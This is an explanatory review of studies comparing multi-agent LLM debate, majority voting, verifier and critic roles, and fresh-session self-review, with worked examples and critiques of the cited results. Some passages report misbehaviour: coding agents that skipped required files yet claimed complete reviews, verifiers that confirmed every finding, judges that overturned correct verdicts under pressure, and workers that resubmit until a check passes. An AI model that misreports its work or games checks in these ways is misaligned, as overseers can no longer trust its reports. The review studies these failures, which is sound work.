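Choi and colleagues also use a mathematical model to explain why the second vote might be no better than the first. Each agent keeps a count of support for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every time it read that answer. The counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities.

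Take an agent reviewing the paging function, with 7 counts for "faulty", which is right, and 3 for "sound". It gives the right answer 70% of the time. It then reads the verdicts of two peers, each of whom is also right with probability 0.7:

- Both peers are right 49% of the time, and the agent's belief in the right answer rises to 9/12, or 75%.
- One is right 42% of the time, and the belief falls to 8/12, or 67%.
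- Neither is right 9% of the time, and the belief falls to 7/12, or 58%.

On average the peers add 1.4 counts for the right answer, so the expected belief is 8.4/12 = 0.7, the same as its starting value. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but has an expected change of zero in each round.

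The theorem requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. (The full rule also adds a count for the agent's own last answer, which gives 9.1/13, again 0.7.) Identical agents that all read one another meet the theorem's condition, as does an agent that only rereads its own answers. The condition can fail when agents read only some of their peers. In a line of three, the middle agent reads more answers than the two at the ends, and their beliefs diverge.

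The martingale result concerns the average agent, and a majority vote can become less accurate even when the average agent does not. Suppose three agents, each with tallies of 7 and 3, read one another's answers once, answer again and vote. Each is still right 70% of the time on average, but the majority is right 78.0% of the time instead of 78.4%. If the agents start with weaker beliefs, with tallies of 0.7 and 0.3, the majority's accuracy drops to 74.5%. Because all three have updated on the same answers, they are more often right or wrong together, which reduces the benefit of voting.

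The neutral result depends on the rule that every answer adds one count, so a careful calculation for 120 customers moves the agent no further than a bare approval does. The theorem therefore describes a debate in which correct answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. In terms of the flip rates introduced earlier, (1 − p)g equals ph. Experiments are needed to find out whether real agents behave this way.

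### Votes before and after debate

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B on seven tests: arithmetic, school math problems, professional medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, everyday knowledge, and judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless. Each test had 100 to 300 questions. The table gives average accuracy across the seven tests for debates in which every agent read every other agent's responses.

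| Method | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Vote on opening answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Voting without discussion had a higher average than debate for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. For Qwen, though, the whole difference came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. Across the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. With Llama, voting still led on those six, 69.7% to 67.2%. Voting therefore at least matched debate here, but the size of its lead depended heavily on the task.

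Stronger models gave similar results, though on fewer tests. With Qwen2.5-32B, the vote scored 94.3% on school math and the best debate scored 94.0%. With three GPT-4 agents, a vote and one round of debate scored within a point of each other on all four tests. In a 2024 study by Smit and colleagues, cited in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), debate also often failed to beat simpler ways of combining answers.

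The evidence for the martingale itself is weaker. Choi and colleagues tracked the average agent's accuracy from round to round and describe it as essentially flat. For Qwen, it was roughly flat on four tests, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% between rounds one and five. The measurements also start at round one, when the average agent scored 54.0% on arithmetic, while a single agent working alone scored 81.4%. If the two figures are comparable, the first exchange lowered accuracy far more than a martingale should.

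The experiment also showed that scores depend on how answers are extracted. The program that looks for the final answer in each agent's text sometimes misses a correct one. When Choi and colleagues required a fixed answer format on the school math problems, the vote scored 94.0% and the two-round debate 88.7%. With the extraction method from Du and colleagues' original debate paper, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 75.3%. Debate apparently can raise scores mainly by getting agents to write answers that the program can read, rather than by improving their reasoning. This may explain part of the advantage over voting that Du and colleagues reported.

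Choi and colleagues then tried to make debate favor correct answers. In one version, any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Average accuracy for Qwen rose to 82.9% after five rounds, but this method requires an answer key. Another version, which doesn't require one, let agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority. It scored 76.3% after two rounds, better than ordinary debate but slightly below the plain vote.

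### When one response outweighs several

Debate could beat voting if agents gave more weight to better responses. Hu and colleagues (2025) model this possibility, as Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*. Their model treats each response as evidence about a latent concept, meaning the underlying idea that produced it. An agent judges each concept by a product:

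P(concept | question, responses) ∝ P(concept) × P(question | concept) × P(response 1 | concept) × P(response 2 | concept) × …

For the paging function, the right concept might be "every customer needs a page" and the wrong one "only full pages count". Suppose an agent starts with even odds and reads two approvals and one bug report. Each approval is 1.5 times as likely under the wrong concept, while the report of twenty missing customers is ten times as likely under the right one. The odds in favour of the right concept become 10/(1.5 × 1.5), or about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 82%. A majority vote would instead approve the function.

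Hu and colleagues call a response like the bug report a correct seed, because it fits the true concept better than any other. They prove that expected accuracy in the next round is higher with a seed than without one. This compares two different sets of responses, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement on the previous round. They also prove, under further conditions, that debate beats the opening vote. In practice, much depends on whether agents can recognise the seed as better evidence, which the equation assumes.

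Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, start from much the same equation but draw a less hopeful conclusion, because an agent can treat repetitions of one opinion as independent evidence. Ten approvals like the ones above multiply the odds against the right concept by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which outweighs a bug report that multiplies the odds in its favor by ten.

They prove three results about this effect. As similar responses accumulate, their shared concept comes to determine an agent's next answer, outweighing the other responses and the question. As the number of identical agents grows, a round of debate becomes less likely to change the concept they favour. When agents share a misconception, the group's expected final accuracy falls as more of them hold it. The first two results describe what happens as groups grow without limit, so they don't show how strong the effect is among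 three or five agents.

Estornell and Liu showed an agent eleven responses and varied how many supported a randomly chosen answer. Agents built on GPT-3.5, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral became more likely to give that answer as its support grew. Because the answer was chosen at random, its popularity was no evidence of whether it was right.

Debate beat a single agent in most of the study's benchmark tests. The largest gain was on arithmetic questions, where six GPT-3.5 agents went from 53% accuracy alone to 88% after ten rounds of debate. But the main results don't compare debate with a vote on the agents' opening answers. Wrong arithmetic answers vary widely, so a vote might have produced much of the same gain.

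Yoa and colleagues argue that the theories are compatible. Debate among interchangeable agents doesn't change accuracy on average, but it helps when some response has an advantage that the other agents can pick up. They therefore propose having one agent answer first and consulting peers only when it seems unsure. The proposal depends on peers often supplying a correct answer to build on in those cases, which are also likely to be the hard ones.

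### Ten agents, with and without peers

A vote on opening answers doesn't show how well isolated agents would do if they could also revise. *The Cost of Consensus* compares such self-correction with debate and with the control described earlier, in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Each team has ten copies of one small model, and every agent answers, revises twice and then votes. A debating agent reads its own last answer and its nine peers' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning.

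The questions came from two tests. GSM-Hard replaces the numbers in school math problems with large, unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard draws on five difficult subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 questions on GSM-Hard, and every other combination of model and test used 100 questions. The researchers ran everything three times.

| Test and model | One agent (%) | Debate (%) | Self-correction (%) | Unrelated reasoning (%) |
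|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate scored below self-correction in all six comparisons, although neither of the Llama differences was statistically significant. In five of the six, it also scored below giving agents reasoning about a different question. That reasoning was coherent and may have demonstrated useful arithmetic or formatting, but the nine attempts at their own question that agents saw in debate should still have helped more.

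In the first round of the Qwen experiment, at least one of the ten agents had the right answer on only 39.7% of GSM-Hard questions, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher. Debate reached 58.8%, at least 19 points above any such vote. Isolated revision scored higher still, so most of debate's apparent benefit here came from giving the agents another try. The opening prompt asked for at most four lines of working, which probably held the agents back. A single Qwen agent told to take more space and check its work scored 43.5%, compared with 25.6% under the short prompt.

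By contrast, the accuracy of Ministral's vote fell from 27.7% in the first round to 20.7% after debate. Its isolated teams succeeded where its debating teams failed in 100 cases, counting repeat runs. In 56% of those cases, a majority of the debating agents had started with the right answer.

#### Individual gains and group losses

Flip rates differed widely among the three models. During debate on GSM-Hard, Ministral agents abandoned 70.0% of their correct answers and fixed 10.7% of their wrong ones. Qwen agents abandoned 6.9% and fixed 18.8%, and Llama agents abandoned 10.9% and fixed 8.0%. Isolated Qwen agents abandoned 6.2% of their correct answers, so reading peers' responses can't account for much of Qwen's loss. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen and Ministral both fixed a larger share of their wrong answers than they abandoned of their correct ones, while Llama did the reverse.

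On GSM-Hard, Qwen's debating agents were individually more accurate than its isolated ones, averaging 56.1% compared with 54.0%. The vote then added 2.7 points to the debating team's score and 7.0 to the isolated team's, so the isolated team finished ahead. Llama's agents followed the same pattern, averaging 36.9% after debate and 32.2% after self-correction, before the vote added 2.4 and 8.8 points respectively. As in the worked example for three agents, discussion can leave each agent no worse, or even better, while making the vote less useful.

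The paper also measures how often a team had the right answer but didn't choose it. The paper calls this the oracle gap, which is the share of questions that at least one agent got right minus the share that the vote got right. After debate on GSM-Hard, the gap was 5.7 points for Qwen, 9.3 for Llama and 32.3 for Ministral. On MMLU-Hard, it ranged from 13.7 to 24.3 points.

Apart from Ministral's collapse, these gaps are weak evidence against debate. The isolated teams had larger gaps on MMLU-Hard, 21.0 points for Qwen and 41.7 for Llama. A varied team will often include one agent with the right answer, sometimes by luck. If ten agents guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time.

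The "modal sycophancy" rate of up to 85.5% also needs careful interpretation. It measures how often agents adopt the most common answer among their peers in the previous round, whether that answer is right or wrong. In two of the appendix experiments, it includes every agent whose answer matches the majority's, even if that agent never changed its answer. The label can therefore be misleading. In a small trial with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the rate reached 95.4%, its highest for a team of non-reasoning models, but the agents abandoned none of their correct answers in the final round. The rate shows that debating agents often agree, but it provides little evidence of why.

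#### Fewer peers, and the cost of reading them

Qwen agents were about as accurate when they read fewer peers. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 59.7% with two peers, 56.7% with four and 58.8% with nine. On MMLU-Hard, all three versions scored within a point of one another, about six points below self-correction. Debate with two peers used less than half as many tokens as debate with nine, so there is little reason to connect every pair of these agents.

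The paper reports that debate uses 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, though the lower figure in its table is 2.2. For Qwen, nearly all of the extra tokens were read rather than written. On GSM-Hard, its debating teams read 15,812 tokens per question and wrote 2,428, while its isolated teams read 3,060 and wrote 2,336. Model providers usually charge less for tokens a model reads than for tokens it writes, so the difference in price would be smaller than the difference in tokens.

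Letting a single agent work longer often took even fewer tokens. When given a larger output limit and told to verify its answer, a single agent beat the debating team in four of the six comparisons, using no more than about 1,500 tokens per question. However, it scored only 43.5% on GSM-Hard with Qwen, compared with the team's 58.8%, so it can't replace a team in every case.

#### How far the results extend

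The main experiment covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with one team size and no special roles. Some of the smaller differences are also fragile. Qwen's six-point loss on MMLU-Hard comes largely from one bad run. Debate scored 63%, 65% and 54% in the three runs, while self-correction scored 68%, 64% and 68%. When the researchers made the agents' answers more random, debate scored slightly higher on the same test, at 61.7% to 60.0%, but the difference was not significant.

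The paper's significance tests also call for some caution. Over three runs of 100 GSM-Hard questions, Llama's self-correcting teams solved about 20 that its debating teams missed, and the debating teams solved about 15 that the self-correcting teams missed. The test the paper names gives a p-value of about 0.50 for those counts, but the paper reports 0.155. Both are far from significant, but the mismatch is a reason not to rely on the p-values for differences of a few points, though Ministral's 27.6-point loss on GSM-Hard doesn't depend on them.

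Answer formats affected this study's results too. In an earlier version of the MMLU-Hard test, agents could write only 350 tokens. Debate made Ministral's answers so long that 82.2% reached the limit before the final line, and debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 points. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap shrank to 3.3 points.

Debate outperformed the alternatives in two of the appendix experiments. Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering, scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate, compared with 87% after self-correction and 86% for a vote on the opening answers. On GSM-Hard, the same model scored 72.0% with debate, slightly below both alternatives. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard with debate and 50.0% without, but debate lowered its MMLU-Hard score by 6.5 points. Each result rests on 100 questions, and the mixed teams ran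 only once. The results suggest that debate's value may depend on the kind of model and task, but they don't establish which combinations benefit.

### Debate and voting on the same budget

Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine answers, so comparing them with a three-answer vote gives debate three times as many attempts. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) corrected for this by comparing debate with a vote over nine independent answers from the same small models. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, but it had no advantage over the nine-answer vote. The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens overall because agents kept rereading the discussion.

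That study also found that, in every case, debate changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Debate can therefore correct mistakes and still be a poor use of resources, because collecting extra independent answers corrects about as many.

*PACE* (2026) counted every token, including those that agents read. Llama-3.1-8B agents debating MMLU-Pro questions used 19,571 tokens per question, enough for about 22 independent answers. Debate was 1.5 points less accurate than the estimate for a vote with the same budget (95% interval: 6.5 points below to 3.5 above). The researchers extrapolated that estimate from 16 answers per question. A later set of 24 answers covered the full budget and put debate 2.6 points behind. These results make a large advantage for debate unlikely on this test, but a small one remains possible.

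Averages like these can hide large differences between questions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared debate with voting on open-weight models. Debate did only slightly better on average because its many wins and losses largely cancelled out. Using debate only on the questions it helps could do better than either method alone. The study tried to predict those questions from three opening votes, but it could identify only where debate was safe, not where it was useful.

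The result also depends on how the isolated agents use their budget. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that voting did at least as well as debate, in line with the other studies. But debate beat a single agent that wrote the same number of tokens in one long chain of reasoning. Tran and Kiela (2026) had found otherwise in an equal-budget comparison. The two papers disagree about how debate compares with long reasoning by one agent, which is not evidence that debate beats voting.

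Adding a judge can also change the result. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two language models answered questions about different cultures and exchanged feedback once. Debate made both models more accurate than self-reflection did in only 9 of 21 settings. When a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, judged the debate, its final answers beat self-reflection in 20 of 21. The judge contributed its own knowledge as well as its reading of the debate, so a fair isolated baseline would give the same judge two answers from agents that had not exchanged feedback.

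Nearly all of this evidence comes from small or older models. The closest test on a recent commercial model is *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), in which three GPT-5.5 Chat agents, acting as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, debated for two rounds whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. Debate had mixed results compared with a single agent. All three agents read the same evidence, so none could offer the others a new source. Because the study compared three agents with only one, it does not show how voting with the same amount of compute would have done. A search in October 2026 found no equal-compute comparison of debate and voting on that year's frontier models. Stronger models may be better at recognising a correct argument from a peer, but they may also produce better independent answers to vote on.

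## Do checkers in a role-based pipeline correct earlier work or confirm it?

A checker in a role-based pipeline often starts from another agent's conclusion, whereas a debating agent forms its own answer before it reads anyone else's. In Song's code-review pipeline, for example, the Verifier only judges what the Worker has already found.

Suppose the Worker reports that the paging function crashes when the customer list is empty. To reject this, the Verifier must work out that the function would calculate zero pages, and then contradict a plausible explanation. Its instructions don't include looking for the twenty missing customers that the Worker overlooked.

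Even a perfect Verifier can therefore improve a review only up to a limit. Researchers often score reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that are real) with recall (the share of real problems that the review reports). F1 equals twice the number of real problems found, divided by the sum of the number reported and the number that exist. If the code has four real problems and the Worker reports five problems, only two of them real, F1 is 4/(5 + 4), or 0.44. A perfect Verifier would reject the three false findings and raise F1 to 4/(2 + 4), or 0.67, but the two problems the Worker missed would keep it below 1.

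Confirmation is useful only if the Verifier confirms real findings more often than false ones:

odds that a confirmed finding is real = odds before the check × P(confirm | real) / P(confirm | false)

The odds that a finding from the Worker is real start at 2 to 3. If a Verifier confirms 90% of real findings and 30% of false ones, its confirmation triples those odds to 2 to 1. A Verifier that confirms everything leaves the odds at 2 to 3, however detailed its justifications.

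### A pilot in which the checkers rejected nothing

Song tested the pipeline on three pieces of work from an earlier study of fresh-session review. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played every role. The Worker produced 15 findings. The Verifier confirmed all 15 with high or medium confidence, and the Director accepted them all, so F1 was 0.329 for the Worker alone, with the Verifier, and with both checkers.

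Song attributes this to sycophancy, because the Verifier wrote confident justifications even for borderline findings. He concludes that effective verification requires withholding earlier conclusions. The pilot shows that two extra checks filtered nothing, but it can't establish why.

The paper doesn't report how many of the 15 findings were wrong. If all of them were real and the Worker had found about a fifth of the existing errors, F1 would also be about 0.33, and confirming everything would have been correct. The pilot also had no Verifier that judged the code without seeing the Worker's conclusions, and another copy of the same model working that way might have approved the same findings. The sample is also tiny. Even if the findings were independent, 15 confirmations out of 15 would be compatible with a true rejection rate of up to about 18%.

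In the paper's contrasting example, isolated analysts helped detect memorised benchmark solutions, but that was a different task, so it can't serve as the control. A better test would mix known false findings with real ones and vary what the Verifier reads, which could be the full finding, the claim without its reasoning, or a neutral question such as what the function does with an empty list. If the Verifier caught more false findings when it read only the question, the Worker's conclusion would be the likely cause of the failures.

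### The same judge with and without an earlier verdict

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Four models judged whether other agents had completed tasks involving databases, files, web research, terminal commands and code repair. The judges could inspect the evidence themselves by reading the full record of the work, running code and querying the results.

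Each judge first assessed every item three times, and its majority answer became its verdict. The researchers then repeated the process, telling the judges in one added note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the set of tasks. In one example, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated, then failed the work because of the note's claim that requirements were unmet.

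A panel of three models classified the harmful flips. For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% were "over-trust", where the judge investigated as before, stated the right conclusion and then overrode it. The smaller open-weight judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. The Claude judges also flipped more often in runs where they took more steps. This may be partly because harder cases take longer, but it is not evidence that more investigation would solve the problem.

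In tests on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a note asserting that an error was present had a much larger effect than one asking the judge to check for it. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler of equal length. Notes attributed to a domain expert had the largest effect, and notes attributed to an earlier language-model judge had the smallest, though it was still substantial. The 40% figure therefore probably overstates the risk in an ordinary pipeline, where the earlier verdict comes from another model. Even so, a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10% of correct verdicts.

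An earlier verdict can also be right when the judge is wrong. Sonnet changed 18% of its correct verdicts after reading a contrary note, but it also corrected 30% of its wrong ones. Brown and colleagues tested four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts overturned (%) | Wrong verdicts corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 30 |
| Instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5 | 12 |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each criterion | 16 | 19 |
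| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8 | 13 |
| Second pass that audits "fail" verdicts | 16 | 29 |

Whether the instruction helps depends on how reliable the earlier verdict is. Let q be the probability that the earlier verdict is right when it contradicts the judge. Without a safeguard, reading that verdict changes the judge's accuracy on these cases by 0.30q − 0.18(1 − q). With the instruction, the change is 0.12q − 0.05(1 − q). The instruction gives the better result only when q is below about 0.42.

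This calculation applies only to notes that offer no evidence. About a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation, and many of the others may have been deference to a note that happened to be right. A Worker's finding normally comes with reasons, which could make it easier to check or more persuasive when wrong.

### When an objection goes back to the author

Many pipelines return a checker's objections to the agent that did the work, and that agent can then abandon correct work. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) reports an experiment on similar pressure, but with a single model and no communication between agents. The model judges whether a hotel review is truthful or fabricated, and scripted user messages in the same conversation then ask it to think again.

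Six models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged 200 reviews, half of them fabricated. The table gives their average accuracy.

| Follow-up after the first answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4 |
| "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer." | 58.6 |
| The user states the opposite view | 54.2 |
| The model lists three reasons for its answer and three against | 56.9 |

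All six models lost accuracy when the user contradicted them. The size of the loss is less certain because the published figures are inconsistent. On average, models changed from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%, which implies a loss of 13.3 percentage points rather than the reported 6.3. The user also contradicted every answer, right or wrong, so some objections were valid. The study is evidence that a bare objection can lower accuracy overall, but it doesn't measure how conclusions spread through a pipeline.

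An objection can also arrive too late. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a group whose verifier responds to what agents believed several steps ago. If agents otherwise keep their estimates, the group's error follows a simple rule:

next error = current error − α × (error δ steps ago)

Here α is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay. Suppose the group's estimate is 100 too high and α is 0.5. Without a delay, the error falls to 50, then 25. With a delay of five steps, the verifier keeps responding to the initial error, so the first six corrections each subtract 50. The estimate is correct after two corrections but 200 too low after six, and the swings then grow. In this model, the error settles only if α stays below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)), a limit of 1 for a delay of one step and about 0.28 for a delay of five.

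Itkin tested this on eight numerical questions with six language models. Ordinary code with access to the right answer computed each correction, and the prompt told agents to follow it. With α at 0.5, estimates swung more widely with a five-step delay than with no delay on all eight questions for five of the six models. This shows that agents can pass on a delayed correction, but because Itkin imposed the correction rule, it doesn't show that verifiers behave this way naturally.

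A more realistic experiment used 400 factual questions. Three agents revised their answers over many steps while reading answers from four peers that were always wrong. The verifier was another call to the same model, and it read the agents' answers along with up to 600 characters of evidence. In one condition it saw their current answers, and in the other it saw their answers from five steps earlier.

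The delay made no clear difference to accuracy. On one set of questions, agents' answers were correct 59.8% of the time without the delay and 61.2% with it. On the other set, the figures were 78.1% and 79.1%. Agents often declined to answer, so Itkin could not establish whether the delay made their errors fluctuate more or less. Every condition included a verifier, so the experiment can't show whether verification helped.

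### Devil's advocates

Designers sometimes try to prevent easy agreement by telling one agent to object. An agent that opposes everything has the same weakness as a Verifier that confirms everything, because its verdict doesn't depend on whether the work is correct. It can help only if the content of its objections leads another agent to reconsider something specific.

An early study, *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024), reported large gains from a team that included a devil's advocate. It used 16 medical cases in which cognitive bias had led doctors to a wrong diagnosis. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo played a junior doctor who made the first diagnosis, a devil's advocate who criticised it, and a recorder who summarised the discussion. Two larger versions of the team added either a specialist or a senior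 doctor who raised possible cognitive biases. The junior doctor then gave a final diagnosis and one alternative.

The researchers ran each team five times on every case, for 80 attempts per team. All the first diagnoses were wrong. After discussion, the three-agent team was correct in 51 attempts (64%), the team with a specialist in 55 (69%) and the team with a senior doctor in 61 (76%).

In one case, a chest X-ray was wrongly described in the record as showing nothing acute, and the junior doctor diagnosed a blood clot in the lung. The team with the senior doctor reached the correct diagnosis, a collapsed lung, in all five attempts. Agents can therefore overturn a mistaken conclusion even when it is in the information they share.

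But the increase from 0% to 76% exaggerates the benefit of discussion. The prompt told the junior doctor to make swift assumptions, which made a poor first answer more likely. The final score also gave credit if either of two diagnoses was correct, while the initial score counted only one. Three human doctors improved from 27% to 48% without any discussion, apparently because the final score also counted their alternative diagnoses.

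Ke and colleagues did not test an isolated control with equal compute, such as a single GPT-4 Turbo agent that made several careful attempts and then offered two diagnoses. All three teams included the devil's advocate, so the results can't show what that role contributed. Fifteen of the cases came from published reports that the model may have read in training. The study is useful as an early demonstration, but it provides little evidence on whether sharing information works better than isolating agents.

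### Checkers that look for failures

Recent coding agents provide stronger evidence that checkers can correct work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on roughly 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. When an agent finished, a separate critic read the task, examined the work and ran its own checks. It then returned its findings to the agent, which could revise the work.

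The critic raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Unlike Song's Verifier, it could search for problems that nobody had reported. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for log files, tested it and called it finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, and the pattern missed it. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed. A failed test like this is easier to act on than a bare objection, because the agent can run it again.

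Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the worker's account the critic used. "Task-first" critics based their checks on the task requirements, while "claim-guided" critics also considered the worker's assumptions and claims. The table gives the average gain in percentage points.

| What the critic read | Terminal-Bench, task-first | Terminal-Bench, claim-guided | SWE-bench, task-first | SWE-bench, claim-guided |
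|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Task, changes and full work history | 9.5 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 6.1 |

Task-first critics gained more in three of the four comparisons, but the differences are small given how few tasks were tested. In one of those three, where critics read only the changes on Terminal-Bench, agents with claim-guided critics finished slightly ahead, at 62.7% to 62.0%, but they had started from a higher baseline and gained less. Withholding the work history helped only task-first critics on SWE-bench, and it reduced the gains on Terminal-Bench. So reading the worker's account did not prevent these critics from finding errors.

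This is compatible with the results of Brown and colleagues, because a checker can abandon some correct judgments and still raise overall accuracy if it finds enough real failures. Their note also presented a verdict on someone else's authority, whereas these critics were assigned to test the work.

Extra effort alone doesn't explain the critic's gains. When agents had to recheck their own work before finishing, the best version gained 6.0 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.2 on SWE-bench. That version and the others that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as the baseline, while the separate critic cost at most 1.25 times as much. But every critic ran on Qwen3.7-Plus, which was not one of the seven coding models, so its different training, as well as its separate context, may explain part of its success.

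A checker that receives claims can also go back to their sources. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes SAURON, a system in which an investigator gathers evidence about an agent's work and proposes claims. A separate verifier checks each claim against the original source and returns rejected claims with a reason. SAURON outperformed two other judges at finding errors in records of agents' work, but this comparison doesn't isolate the verifier's contribution.

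Designers still need to verify that the checks took place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or did not mention the skipped files. The paper also cites a study in which agents noticed an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

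Repeated checking creates a further risk of false approval. In *Danus* (2026), a system for mathematical research, a worker submits one claim at a time to a fresh verifier with no memory of earlier submissions. If the verifier rejects the claim, the worker revises and resubmits it until it passes. The developers report essentially no false approvals on the problems they tested, apart from rare proofs that skipped steps or relied on a faulty reference.

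A less accurate verifier would be vulnerable to this loop. If it wrongly approved 2% of bad proofs, and each attempt were independent, a worker that submitted 20 bad proofs would have a 33% chance of getting at least one approved. A pipeline that allows many retries therefore needs a much lower rate of false approvals than one that checks each piece of work once.

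## Does review in a fresh session reduce bias toward one's own work?

The critics in Zhang and colleagues' experiment found real failures, but they ran on a different model from the agents they checked. A user with only one model can ask it to review its own work, either in the session that produced the work or in a new one. Using a new session makes sense if the history of the work would mislead the reviewer more than inform it, because the new session leaves that history out.

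### How a session's history could bias a review

One possible cause is anchoring. In the paging example, the model decided early to round down and wrote the rest of the function around that choice. When it rereads the session, it may check the later steps against that choice without questioning the choice itself. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song cites experiments by Lou and Sun (2025) that found anchoring in language models.

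The model may also prefer its own output. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models recognise text they have written and rate it above comparable text from other sources. In the old session, the chat format marks the function as the model's own. In a new session, the function is in the user's message, which removes that label, but the model may still recognise the style as its own.

A long context could also cause a model to miss errors, even if it has no bias toward its own work. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models use the middle of a long input less than its beginning and end. Hong and colleagues (2025) found that 18 models performed worse as their input grew. If the user wrote "print every customer" halfway through a session of 50,000 tokens, a model reviewing the work in that same session may overlook that instruction.

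Each cause suggests a different remedy. A user could reduce anchoring by deleting the reasoning behind the function, and self-preference by keeping the history but presenting the function as a colleague's work. Replacing the session with a short summary would address length. A fresh session addresses all three causes at once, so if the review improved, the user would not know which of them had mattered.

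*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, found no consensus on how well models correct themselves. A later benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, found that self-correction methods can improve accuracy.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models miss errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's. He gave each model the same error in two places. In one condition, the error appeared in the user's message, and the model wrote a reply. In the other, he inserted the error into the model's own unfinished reply and let the model continue. He then checked whether the model reached the right answer, and calculated:

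blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in the user's message and 28% of those in its own reply, its blind spot is 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The model still fails to recover from 72% of the errors in its own reply.

The errors came from three datasets. The first had 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. The second had 1,313 solutions to school math problems with a planted mistake in the reasoning. The third had 448 solutions in which a language model had made the mistake itself. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning. It was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

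Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since each model often corrected the error when it came from the user. But the two conditions differ in the error's position in the conversation as well as its apparent author. A model continuing its own reply can stop after the error, while a model answering a user has to begin a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

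This limits what we can infer about reviews from the blind spot. When a user asks for a review in the same session, the model also begins a new reply and is explicitly told to look for mistakes. Song suggests that same-session review triggers the blind spot, but did not measure whether it does.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in fine-tuning examples. In five ordinary collections, the median example contained none. In two large collections of reasoning models' output, the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without training or changing the apparent author.

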